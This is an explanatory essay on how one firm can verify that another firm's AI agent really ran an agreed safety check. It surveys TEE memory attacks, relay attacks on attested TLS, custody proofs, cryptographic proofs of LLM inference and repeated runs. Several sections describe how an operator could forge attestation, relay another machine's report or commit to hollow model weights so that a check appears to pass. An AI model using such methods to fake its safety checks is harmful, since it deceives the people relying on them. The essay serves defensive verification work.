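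Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, an attack that uses a hardware device to interfere with memory. KU Leuven says the device cost less than €50 and gave access to memory that should have stayed protected. The same team's earlier attack, BadRAM, used equipment that SecurityWeek priced at $10. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but Battering RAM bypassed those fixes.

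At that point, B could still have asked A to use a newer server. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) describes WireTap and Battering RAM as specific to Intel's third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory. But it also acknowledges that the WireTap researchers have since extended their method to DDR5 and to Intel's three later generations of server processors.

Chuang and colleagues built their equipment from second-hand parts for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. They extracted the key that Intel's software uses to certify attestation keys, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report without using a TEE. Intel's attestation rated the machines they took the key from as fully up to date, so B's rule of refusing old versions would not have helped.

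The AMD result was narrower. The researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine, but they did not take AMD's attestation key. Their device sat outside the processor, and it worked even though OpenSSL's signing code takes the same time for every key and AMD's feature for hiding encrypted memory from the hypervisor was switched on. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that SGX and TDX hold the attestation key in main memory, where an attack of this kind can reach it. But A would not need the attestation key if the check used OpenSSL to sign "passed", because A could forge that result with the check's own key.

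TEE.fail also affected AI services that use NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing. Users of these services rely on one report for the GPU and another for the virtual machine that sends it work. Once Chuang and colleagues could forge the virtual machine's TDX report, they could present an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, without breaking into the GPU. They tested this on two applications, one of them a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran outside any TEE. If A's agent used such a service, B could receive valid-looking evidence from two chip makers and still not know which model had produced the order.

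BuilderNet uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for Ethereum and handles millions of dollars a month. Chuang and colleagues showed that one of its operators could extract secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. They also recovered the master key of Secret Network, which some of the same researchers had extracted from a vulnerable PC in 2022. This time they read one participant's private key directly from its enclave, without a forged report, so better protection for Intel's attestation keys would not have prevented this attack.

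DDRop is cheaper than TEE.fail and easier to conceal. De Meulemeester and colleagues put the cost of the parts at $159, excluding research and assembly, and they have published their designs, so anyone else building the device could skip most of the research. The attacker needs one brief visit to the machine and can do the rest through software. The earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, but DDRop's board is small and runs at full speed. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop was the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system instead of only reading from it.

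In TDX's default mode, the researchers read another virtual machine's memory and switched on its debugging feature. They then restored the original data, which left the victim's attestation unchanged. An optional, stricter mode adds an integrity code to each block and should prevent this kind of tampering with someone else's virtual machine.

The stricter mode doesn't protect B, because A would be attacking its own virtual machine. De Meulemeester and colleagues started a virtual machine they controlled, replaced its measurement with that of a legitimate program, and obtained a valid attestation report. They say this forgery remains possible in the stricter mode. A could use it to run an altered check and still obtain a valid report showing the agreed check's measurement.

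### Are physical attacks in scope?

The chip makers do not regard these results as product failures. AMD said it planned no mitigations for TEE.fail because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel said TEE.fail did not change its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

They have a fair case. Intel published a table showing which protections were missing four years before these attacks exploited the gaps, so a customer who read the documentation could have known. A processor also has limited means of protecting the rest of the machine. In a comment on Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), Rob Stubbs argues that resisting every physical threat would take the kind of tamper protection found in hardware security modules, specialized devices for storing keys. He thinks TEEs are still valuable against malicious software on the same machine.

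The researchers reply that many customers use TEEs because they don't want to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that anyone can join from anywhere with a valid attestation report. Operators on these networks own their machines and can profit from cheating. Schneier goes further, saying physical access is exactly the threat these products are supposed to address.

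Intel's own paper gives the researchers some support. Johnson and colleagues write there that most hardware owners would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us" to keep data private. But a cloud provider that owns the hardware can also open it, so it cannot fully keep that promise if the security guarantees exclude physical attacks.

Whoever is right, AMD's position on TEE.fail means there will be no fixed version for B to insist on. B therefore has to treat every valid report from these systems as conditional on nobody having attached a device to the machine.

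In October 2025, The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. That is only mildly reassuring, because a successfully forged attestation looks genuine. KU Leuven says that Battering RAM leaves no trace either.

### Why a patch cannot restore the protection

Intel blocked several software attacks on SGX with new microcode. But microcode cannot replace the fixed circuit that encrypts data between the processor and memory, and Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it cannot update the encryption engine this way. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic as of 2026.

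A new chip could restore the missing guarantees, but each known method has a price:

- **Bringing back the tree** would take up memory and slow down programs that use a lot of it, which is why Intel removed it.
- **Adding integrity codes** is already possible on some Intel processors. Intel stores a 28-bit code for each block in space normally used for correcting memory errors. This uses no extra memory or bandwidth, but the server becomes less reliable because it can correct fewer errors. It also leaves replay unsolved.
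- **Redesigning memory protection** might cost less than the tree. *Secure Scattered Memory* describes a research design that prevents replay and runs 10% slower than the encryption now in use.

A 10% slowdown would hardly matter to B, whose check does a little arithmetic a few times a day, but it would matter a great deal to a cloud provider if it applied to every confidential virtual machine in a data centre.

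Software on existing chips can make encrypted bytes repeat less often. In a comment on Schneier's post, a reader quotes a passage describing one method, which adds a 64-bit counter to every 64 bits of data before encryption. This would double the memory the data needs. It also would not guarantee that the data is fresh, because an old block with its old counter would still decrypt correctly.

The rule on A's debts takes a few hundred lines of code, which would fit easily within the 512 MB that early SGX could protect. The operating system and the language model account for nearly all the rest of the memory the system needs. A future processor could therefore put the check and its signing key in a small, strongly protected region and leave everything else under weaker encryption. Johnson and colleagues note that SGX's design already allows for more than one form of memory protection. B can't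 just ask A to use an old PC, though, because those processors have the software flaws that let researchers steal attestation keys without opening the machine.

### Someone else's data centre or A's own office

The risk a device poses depends heavily on where it is. If A rents its server from a large cloud provider, A would need help from someone inside the provider to carry out one of these attacks.

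De Meulemeester and colleagues list the people who might provide that help or act on their own, including technicians, administrators and contractors with access to the racks. Somebody could also plant a device while the server is in transit, or a government could compel the provider to allow access. Guards and cameras reduce the risk from insiders but cannot remove it, especially since TEE.fail takes three minutes, according to the account that Schneier quotes. However, TEE.fail and DDRop also require control of the server's software, which a technician with a key to the room may not have. The provider would also have much to lose if customers found out, and nothing obvious to gain from helping a small importer buy components on credit.

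If the server is in A's office, A needs no accomplice. It already controls the hypervisor and the firmware, it can take as long as it likes, and nobody else will inspect the machine. The equipment costs far less than the €20,000 of components A could obtain with a single order. The main obstacle is skill, and A could hire someone who has it.

B should therefore give the same attestation report different weight in the two cases. The earlier estimate that A has a 2% chance of faking a report may suit a guarded data centre, where a valid report would multiply B's odds by 50. If B puts the chance at 20% for a server in A's office, a valid report multiplies the odds by only 5. These percentages are guesses, but B has to make a guess like this before it ships anything.

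Moving the check to a data centre that neither firm owns would remove most of A's opportunity to tamper with the hardware. But A could keep a second server in its office, forge a report there and tell B that it came from the data centre. B would then need evidence of where the machine was, or at least of who managed it, which an ordinary attestation report doesn't provide. As a stopgap, Sakurai proposes that the organization managing a machine sign a certificate for the processor's identification number.

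## Can a verifier tell which machine answered and who controls it?

Suppose A tells B that its agent and the check run on a rented server in a large data centre. B sends a challenge and gets back a valid report from a fully updated processor. In fact, the agent runs on an ordinary server in A's office. That server passed B's challenge to a second machine, which runs the agreed check, and presented the second machine's report as its own.

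Bryan Parno described an early version of this relay attack in 2008 and called it the "cuckoo attack", after the bird that leaves its eggs in other birds' nests. Malware on a person's computer forwards the person's challenge to a security chip in the attacker's computer. The person then receives a healthy report about the attacker's computer instead of their own.

What A gains depends on how B uses the report:

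- If the report contains only the challenge and the measurement, nothing connects it to later messages. The office server can skip the check and write "passed".
- If the report also contains the check's public key, and B wants a matching signature on every "passed", the office server has to send each order to the second machine. The check then does examine the order, but B still doesn't know where that machine is.
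- If the check's private key leaks, the office server can sign "passed" itself.

The last case is realistic, because the researchers behind StackWarp and TEE.fail recovered keys of this kind.

### Joining a report to a connection

Many services rely on an encrypted connection instead of signing each message. They usually use TLS, which also protects ordinary web traffic. A TLS connection opens with a handshake, in which the client and server exchange random numbers and work out a shared secret, the server proves its identity with a private key, and both sides derive the keys that will encrypt their data. Attested TLS adds an attestation report so that the client can tell whether the connection leads to a TEE running the expected code.

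The server can produce the report before, during or after the handshake. Sardar's *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* describes diversion attacks on Intel's RA-TLS, which uses a report produced before the handshake, and on a draft standard in which the server produces one during it. In a diversion attack, a connection meant for a legitimate server silently ends up at a compromised machine (SC Media, *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*, 2026).

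Later work found relay attacks as well. Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, studied designs that produce the report during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. The property they wanted was roughly this, for any report e and any keys x and y:

if the client accepts e on a connection with key x, and the server produced e for a connection with key y, then x = y.

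In a relay attack, B shares key x with A's office server, but the genuine machine produced its report for a separate connection with a different key, y.

The researchers applied this test to three secrets that the handshake produces in turn. The last one encrypts the data itself, so it matters most to B. Seven designs failed the test for that key. They differ in what the server puts in the report to tie it to the connection:

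| Contents of the report | Where designers used it |
| --- | --- |
| The client's random number from TLS | Meta's AI service, in an earlier specification |
| A separate challenge from the client | No product named |
| A value computed from the start of the handshake | No product named |
| The server's public key | No product named |
| The challenge and the handshake value | No product named |
| The challenge and the server's public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium project, Meta's updated specification |
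| The challenge, the public key and the handshake value | An earlier draft standard |

In the first design, an attacker between the client and a genuine server can pass the random number to the server and return the report to the client, without stealing a key. Designs that include the server's public key are harder to attack because the attacker also needs the matching private key. The attacker might get that key through a bug, or because somebody supplied it from outside the TEE when the program started.

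CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, describes a relay attack with an extracted key on Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads in TEEs. It has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, give a history of the disclosure:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 7 October 2025 | Researchers first report the flaw to a vendor |
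| 26 March 2026 | The CVE entry appears |
| 22–23 July 2026 | The consortium project archives its code, and the proponents of a draft standard withdraw it |
| 29 July 2026 | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory |
| 4 September 2026 | Privasys, another vendor, moves to reports produced after the handshake |

In September 2026, the researchers still considered both Contrast and Meta's service vulnerable. Meta's service processes WhatsApp messages inside TEEs, for instance to summarize them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a security review from before the launch. The reviewers warned that if reports weren't guaranteed to be fresh, a fake server anywhere could replay one from a single compromised session. They say Meta fixed this and the other flaws they found. Sardar says the review missed the relay attacks, and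 the table suggests why a fresh challenge wasn't enough to prevent them. The challenge rules out an old report but not a new one from another machine.

Sardar and colleagues also compare the score of 7.5 with 5.9 for Fabricked, the software attack on AMD's processors, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores don't support this conclusion for B. TEE.fail has no score because Intel and AMD put it out of scope. An operator who uses Fabricked can also forge a report without first stealing the key that CVE-2026-33697 requires.

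A chip maker could fairly say that the hardware did its job, since a genuine processor signed a true statement about the code it had loaded. Sardar and colleagues likewise trace the core problem to binding a report to a server that the client has not yet authenticated. New software can therefore fix this problem, but no update can stop TEE.fail on existing processors.

Their proposed fix is to finish the handshake and then request a report tied to a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. A's office server would share one secret with B and another with the genuine machine, so a report produced for the second connection would fail B's check. The agreed code must use only the secret of its own connection. Otherwise, A could ask it to sign the secret shared with B. A client can also repeat the request during a long connection.

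The fix needs more testing, since Sardar said in his talk that his group's proposal was still undergoing formal analysis. He also has a stake in the outcome, because the proposal competes with a draft that keeps the early report and adds a later one. Sardar and colleagues concede that the later report may prevent relays, but argue that the early one then adds complexity without any benefit.

### Memory, code and custody

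With the fix in place, B would know that its connection ends inside a virtual machine running the agreed check. The virtual machine could still be in A's storeroom. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses TEEs, separates three claims that people often run together:

| Claim | Evidence B could get | How the claim could be false |
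| --- | --- | --- |
| The processor protects the check's memory | Certificates for a genuine, updated processor | A exploits a new flaw or attaches a device to the memory |
| The processor measured this code | The attestation report | A forges the report or relays another machine's |
| This party has custody of the machine | A statement signed by that party or a witness | The machine has moved, or the signer is lying |

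The essay illustrates the gap between the second claim and the third with Google's confidential virtual machines. Google publishes the firmware they load, so anyone with a suitable Intel processor can load the same file at home and get a report that looks just like one from Google's cloud.

In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose using the TPM to locate the machine. They reject timing the machine's answers because network delays are noisy, and asking for its GPS position because location sensors need extra hardware.

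### Tying a virtual machine to a building

Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) gives B a TEE report that traces back to Intel and a TPM report that traces back to the cloud provider. Comparing the two reports is not enough, because A could run the confidential virtual machine in its office and forward only the TPM requests to a cloud server it rents. Both reports would contain B's challenge, and if the two machines ran the same software, the measurements would match too.

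DCEA therefore links the reports. In the more demanding case, A rents a whole server and controls its hypervisor:

1. When the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and a virtual TPM, which is a software version of the chip. The physical TPM records the results.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while the physical TPM holds the approved measurements.
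3. The physical TPM signs a statement naming that key. The cloud provider has already certified the physical TPM as one of its own.
4. The confidential virtual machine puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its attestation report.
5. B checks both reports, their certificates, the challenge and the hash.

If A alters the hypervisor to help it cheat, the measurements change and the key stops working. The approved software must also refuse to answer for virtual machines on other servers, because otherwise A could query that software from the office without altering anything. Someone therefore has to read its code, and Rezabek and colleagues want it to be open source.

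If B accepts the evidence, the virtual machine and the TPM are provably on the same physical platform, provided that nobody tampers with the hardware and the cloud provider issues its certificates honestly. The guarantee is weaker if A rents an ordinary virtual machine, because B must then trust the provider to run the virtual TPM properly as well as to certify it honestly.

The prototype ran on Intel TDX servers in Google's cloud. DCEA doesn't yet work with AMD SEV-SNP, which lacks registers for measuring what loads after startup. The Proof of Cloud alliance has adopted DCEA as the second of its three planned levels of assurance. According to the Ritual essay, only the first level was operating in the first half of 2026. At that level, human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular machine, which is hard to do for thousands of processors.

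### Signed statements of ownership

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) is simpler. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines it as a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. SGX and TDX reports already carry an identifier for the machine, so B looks for a statement with the same identifier. The owner or a firm acting for the owner signs the statement, not Intel, and B has to decide in advance whose signatures to accept.

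An endorsement can remain valid after it stops being true. Suppose a hosting firm sells an old server to A. If somebody resets the server to its factory settings, it gets a new identifier and the old endorsement no longer matches. Otherwise, B will still see it as the hosting firm's machine, even though it is in A's office. The proposal has no way to revoke a single endorsement. The signer can revoke the certificate behind its signature, but that also cancels every other endorsement made under that certificate. Endorsements last five years by default in Intel's software, though Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods.

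POE also doesn't cover the software beneath the virtual machine. Rezabek and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider or employee could run an altered hypervisor on a properly endorsed machine. They suggest using POE to identify the owner and DCEA to check the hypervisor.

In July 2026, POE was still an individual proposal to the IETF, not an adopted standard. The first release of Intel's POE tool only extracted identifiers, according to Benny_Intel's notice in the Intel forum post *Platform Ownership Endorsements*. According to the Ritual essay, no one had announced an equivalent for AMD SEV-SNP.

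Some clouds already offer their own evidence of custody. The essay's survey, from the first half of 2026, found large differences:

- Amazon signs the reports for Nitro Enclaves, so the same signature covers the code and Amazon's custody.
- Microsoft's Azure provides a certificate chain for its virtual TPMs that identifies the machine as Azure's. But on TDX, the main hardware measurement covers a layer of Microsoft's software, and B has to use the virtual TPM to learn about the customer's operating system.
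- Google had no such signature for ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP virtual machines, though it was reportedly working on one. It does sign tokens for Confidential Space, a more restricted service that runs customers' packaged programs.
- OVH and OpenMetal, two smaller hosting companies, offered no evidence of custody.

Secret Network, the blockchain whose master key researchers extracted twice, uses Azure's signature in this way. A computer in Azure can join without manual approval, but any other computer must be on an approved list or be voted in.

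### Trusting the cloud operator again

Confidential virtual machines were supposed to let customers use a cloud without trusting its operator. A custody proof makes that trust necessary again, because it helps only if the operator named in the proof doesn't attack the machine or let anyone else do so. One reader of the Ritual essay asked whether its argument amounted to "we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS". The writer replied that TEEs fail specifically when an attacker holds the machine, and that a large cloud prevents attackers from getting hold of it.

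B suspects A, not the cloud, so B can still gain a lot from the trade. B earlier put A's chance of faking a report at 20% in its own office and 2% in a guarded data centre. Without evidence of custody, B must use the 20% figure, because a dishonest A would choose the office and lie about it. Suppose A also has a 3% chance of getting a false custody proof. Even if A tries both to fake the report in the data centre and to get a false custody proof, its chance of success is at most 5% (2% + 3%). A valid report with a custody proof therefore multiplies B's odds by at least 1/0.05, or 20, instead of 5.

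The case for relying on the operator is mostly practical. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical access control, according to the essay. To carry out an attack with a memory device, someone would have to obtain the equipment, get it past the guards and install it on a live server, and anyone involved might talk. Rezabek and colleagues also rely on the provider wanting to protect its reputation. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google before moving to Apple. She calls it a bad idea to try to remove the host from the trust boundary, and sees the technology's purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive".

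Flashbots, a blockchain research firm whose staff co-wrote the DCEA paper, says the physical-access gap barely matters to an ordinary company using a large cloud, because the company has a contract with the provider. But if A rents the server, the contract protects A more than B, who is not a party to it and may have no claim against the provider when something goes wrong.

The first objection is that some attacks don't require physical access to the server. The host supplies configuration tables that contain code, and the guest's operating system runs that code with access to its private memory. The essay says Google published no signed reference values for these tables, so a customer could not confirm that the tables were harmless. One employee with enough access might be able to exploit this.

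Governments can also secretly compel a provider to cooperate. The essay cites more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which are US demands for records that can forbid the recipient from revealing them. It also suggests that such a letter could obtain processor keys from Intel or AMD, though the writer admits this is speculation. But a secret order would remove the commercial deterrent, because customers would never find out. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, told The Register that confidential computing alone could not meet the requirements of digital sovereignty. For a European ministry that rents from an American cloud, proof that the machine is in that cloud may be a reason for concern.

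The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital rights group, objects to relying on server-side TEEs for private messages. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) explain that end-to-end encryption helps provide mathematical guarantees that a messaging company cannot read what people send. They are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on a phone, but they dispute that a TEE resolves the conflict with secure messaging when a feature needs a company's server. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, a post introducing an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, makes a similar complaint about Meta's service. It calls the foundations of confidential cloud computing shaky, especially against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and recommends local processing as the baseline for anyone who wants AI in a chat.

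These objections are strongest where users need protection from the company that holds the machine. A perfect custody proof for Meta's service would show WhatsApp users that their messages were on a machine held by Meta, which is what they were worried about. In B's case, the cloud provider has no stake in A's order, so the same proof is much more useful.

### When A owns the building

If the server stays in A's office, an honest endorsement would name A as the owner, which B already knew. A could also set up a small hosting company, transfer the server to it and have the company sign the endorsement, and every signature would be valid. B therefore needs a list of custodians it accepts, and a reason for accepting each one beyond its ability to sign.

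An outsider could vouch for A's office instead. Rezabek and colleagues suggest that a trusted certifier could combine attestation with tamper-evident enclosures and records from intrusion detectors. That would give B some evidence that nobody had opened the server since the certifier sealed it. But the certifier would have to inspect the machine before sealing it, and A would then have months alone with the enclosure. For orders of €20,000 or less, B would probably find it cheaper to insist that A rent a server from a cloud on the list.

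## Can cryptographic proofs or repeated runs replace trusted hardware?

B can trust an attestation report from A's office only if B trusts the chip that produced it, and A can physically open that chip. B has alternatives that don't rely on the chip. A could attach a mathematical proof to each result, or other firms could repeat the computation and compare answers. If A's agent uses outside services, a third party could help A prove what those services sent.

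### What a succinct proof guarantees

Let F be the agreed check and x the order together with B's challenge. Let w be data that A wants to keep private, such as its ledger, and y the result. A first publishes a commitment C, a hash of w mixed with a random number, which fixes w without revealing it. A then sends B the result y and a proof π. The proof is "succinct" if B can check it with much less work than running F.

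The property that matters most to B is soundness. For any host with realistic computing power,

Pr[B accepts π, but no w that matches C gives F(w, x) = y] ≤ ε,

where ε is negligible, meaning too small for A to succeed in any practical number of attempts. For example, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, gives a proof system for language models with an error of 2^−103, or about one in 10^31. A proof can also be zero-knowledge, which means that B learns nothing from it except that the claim is true.

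A short proof can cover a long computation because a polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere is zero at no more than d points. A encodes the record of its computation so that a certain polynomial is zero everywhere exactly when every step followed the rules. B checks whether the polynomial is zero at a single random point. If d is a million and there are 2^124 points to choose from, a false record passes about once in 2 × 10^31 attempts.

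A has to commit to the record before it learns which point B will test. A usually gets the point by hashing its commitment, so it can produce the whole proof without waiting for B.

Opening the server gives A no advantage here, because B isn't relying on any secret inside it. The relay attack is also pointless, since a proof is equally good whichever computer produced it. However, B shouldn't multiply its odds by 10^31, because the software may have bugs. If B thinks there is a 1% chance that A knows of an exploitable bug, a valid proof multiplies B's odds by about 100.

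Proving the €100,000 rule would take little computation. The arithmetic is trivial, and most of the work would go into showing that the ledger matches its hash. Solberg needs 2.8 microseconds of proving time for each 64-byte block of hashing, so a one-megabyte ledger would take about 0.05 seconds, plus a commitment step that Solberg has not yet timed. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so A would need a different version to keep its ledger private.

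### Proving what a language model produced

Many safety checks are language models, which take far more computation than a spending rule. In December 2025, Grigor and colleagues judged that proofs were practical only for small and medium networks, up to about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Less than a year later, researchers had produced proofs for the output of models thousands of times larger.

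Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces one of these systems, FlashProve. A provider commits to its model's weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and then proves that each reply came from those weights. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) presents a separate system that proves only a random sample of the computation, and also lists results for older systems.

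| System | Model and number of parameters | Hardware | Proving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZKML (2024) | GPT-2, 81 million | 128 virtual processors | 3,652 seconds |
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMa-2, 13 billion | One A100 GPU | 803 seconds |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | Ordinary processor | 22 seconds |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | One H100 GPU | About 110 tokens per second |
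| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |
| FlashProve-Next (November 2026) | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | One RTX 6000D GPU | 450 seconds, for a sample of the computation |

These systems prove different things about different amounts of text, so the table shows a trend but does not rank them. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) gives the clearest comparison, reporting that the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

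Generating a proof still takes much more computation than running the model. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports an overhead of 72 to 94 times the normal GPU time for FlashProve. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as running its model, and a 4,096-token proof costs 6.4 cents. This overhead would be far too expensive for a service that answers millions of questions a day, but it is negligible for an €18,000 order.

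Proving a safety filter's computation could take even less time. If proving time falls in proportion to a model's size, Sable would need about 23 seconds for 4,096 tokens with a filter of 8 billion parameters. For much smaller models, *NanoZK* (2026) describes proving one layer at a time. Proving one type of layer component took about 6.3 seconds, but the total for a model the size of GPT-2 is an extrapolation.

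B has to check exactly what a proof covers. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, points out that FlashProve's default policy checks only one token, the model's most likely next token. An optional policy checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. One token may be enough for a filter that answers "safe" or "unsafe", but not for an agent's long reply. Sable covers the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop.

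Using these proofs also reduces the model's accuracy. Language models normally calculate with rounded decimals, but the proofs work with whole numbers, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a whole-number version. Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. On two Qwen3 models, scores for general knowledge and mathematics fell by no more than 1.7 percentage points. If A's filter ran this way, B would want test results for the whole-number version rather than the original.

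Song objects that providers don't serve the whole-number version. FlashProve-Next instead checks the ordinary decimal calculation and allows for a small rounding error at each step. It is much slower for its model's size, and by default it guarantees nothing about a reply if less than half of the computation was wrong.

The provider also has to commit to the right weights. Song cites the "Hollow-LLM" attack, in which a provider commits to a nominally large model whose weights are mostly zeros or follow a simple pattern, and which therefore takes little computation to run. Every proof would still be valid, so B needs a reason to believe that the committed weights belong to a model that somebody has tested. For an open model, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published weights. For a closed one, an evaluator could publish the commitment along with its test results. *AViD Workshop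 2026* describes an auditor using a commitment this way to confirm that the model now running is the one that third parties evaluated.

The software itself needs auditing. FlashProve's team used the proof checker Lean to prove the protocol sound. But according to Pogorelec, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

### Proving what an outside service sent

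A's server may not run the language model itself. Many agents use one hosted by a company such as OpenAI, and the operator's server only writes the prompts, calls the tools and passes on the results. A then cannot prove the model's computation, which took place on OpenAI's machines, but it can try to prove what those machines sent back.

A's own copy of the exchange is not enough. The two ends of a TLS connection share the keys that encrypt and authenticate the data, so A could invent a reply and encrypt it just as OpenAI would have. A notarized web transcript, or Web Proof, prevents this by splitting A's end of the connection in two:

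1. A's server connects to the service together with a notary, which is a third party. Neither of them can complete the session without the other.
2. The service receives an ordinary web request and doesn't have to change anything.
3. At the end, the notary signs a commitment to the transcript. It never sees the text.
4. A shows B whichever parts of the transcript it chooses, leaving out its password, for instance. B checks these parts against the notary's signature.

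B could use this to learn about A's debts. A could log in to its bank's website and prove to B how much it owes on a loan, without the bank's help.

Grigor and colleagues built VET (Verifiable Execution Traces) to apply such proofs to whole agents. They assume the host is fully malicious but cannot break standard cryptography or corrupt the outside services. They also assume the verifier may try to learn private information, so proofs must be able to hide access keys and private prompts.

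VET centers on an agent identity document, which lists the agent's language model and tools and specifies how to verify each one. In a sample document, the entry for the model contains its name and web address, the notary's public key, and the hashes of two small programs. One program turns the agent's text into a web request, and the other extracts the answer from the response. B can check that the transcript is consistent with both programs, so A can't use an altered program to misreport a genuine answer. The agent's identity is a hash of the whole document, so A can't change an entry and keep the same identity. Grigor and colleagues show that if the proof for every component is sound, the combined proof is sound too.

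In the reported tests, notarized calls typically took less than three times as long as direct calls, but the ratio depended heavily on the length of the conversation. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, a direct call took 1.8 seconds. The first notarized message took 2.5 seconds and the thirty-second took 6.6, because each request sends the entire conversation again. By the thirty-second message, four of the five models tested took more than three times as long as direct calls, and the worst case was 7.9 times. An agent can limit this growth by summarizing older messages. The model's size makes little difference to the overhead, because the notary's processing depends on the amount of text.

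VeriTrade is an agent built to test VET in use. It trades on a cryptocurrency exchange by collecting prices and prediction-market data, asking Claude Haiku 4.5 what to trade, and attaching proofs to each decision. The market data is public, so it passes through a TEE proxy, a relay in protected hardware that can read the traffic and attests to what each side sent. The calls to Claude contain an access key and perhaps private prompts, so they use Web Proofs instead. A decision took 5.8 seconds on average over 20 runs, compared with 4.2 seconds when the calls to Claude also went through the proxy. This is fast enough for an agent that trades periodically, but the test did not measure how well the system withstands a host that tries to cheat.

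VET assumes that every outside service behaves as documented, so a model company could secretly answer with a cheaper model and still produce a valid transcript. FlashProve addresses this problem with proofs that a company could in principle send with each reply.

The notary is another weak point. If A ran the notary or shared profits with it, A could invent a conversation with its bank. B therefore has to choose the notary or require several independent organizations to share the role. Running the notary in a TEE lengthened a 32-message session by only 12%, but B would then depend on protected hardware again.

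Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET doesn't guarantee freshness. In June, A could present its bank balance from March, unless B requires a date or a fresh challenge in the transcript. A could also withhold unfavorable transcripts, which no proof about a single transcript can prevent.

### Repeating the run on other machines

B could also have two other firms repeat the check. A gives them the order, the ledger and the agreed check, and they report their results directly to B. If A reports "passed" and one of them reports "blocked", B knows that at least one result is wrong. One honest operator is enough to expose a difference, even if all the others lie, provided that the check gives the same answer on every honest machine.

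B still has to find out which operator is wrong. For the spending rule, B could rerun the check. For a longer computation, each operator can commit to its intermediate results, and a referee can search for the first step where they disagree, halving the range each time. With a billion steps, this takes about 30 rounds, and the referee then repeats only that step. Song describes Verde, a system that applies this approach to machine learning and needs at least one honest operator.

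When other firms repeat the run, they see A's ledger, and B has to believe that at least one of them is independent of A. A zero-knowledge proof avoids both problems. A group that must jointly maintain a changing record, rather than repeat a finished calculation, needs more than one honest member.

Repeatability is no problem for a rule that adds up whole cents, but it is for language models. Computers round decimals after each operation, so the order of addition can change the total. For example, take a machine that keeps three significant digits:

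- (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, because it rounds 100.4 down to 100 both times.
- 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101, because it rounds 100.8 up.

The order in which a GPU adds numbers may depend on its design and on how many other requests it is processing. A different order changes the result only slightly, but that can be enough to change a token, and the model then continues from different text. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the first systematic study of the problem ran models on 12 combinations of hardware and settings. Even when the models always chose the most likely token, nearly every answer from the reasoning models diverged between combinations within about the first 100 tokens. Accuracy on a mathematics test varied by up to 9%.

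One response is to make the runs identical. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a service that needs this because it settles disputes by comparing independent runs, and a difference of one bit would make an honest operator look dishonest. Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab found a way to fix the order of addition on a given type of GPU, but this makes the main calculations about 20% slower. *LLM-42* (2026) presents a method that generates text at normal speed, checks it with a repeatable calculation, and goes back whenever the two disagree. Both methods work only within one type of GPU. The system in *Accelerating the Mitigation* makes the main calculations identical across types, so two firms with different machines could compare their answers directly.

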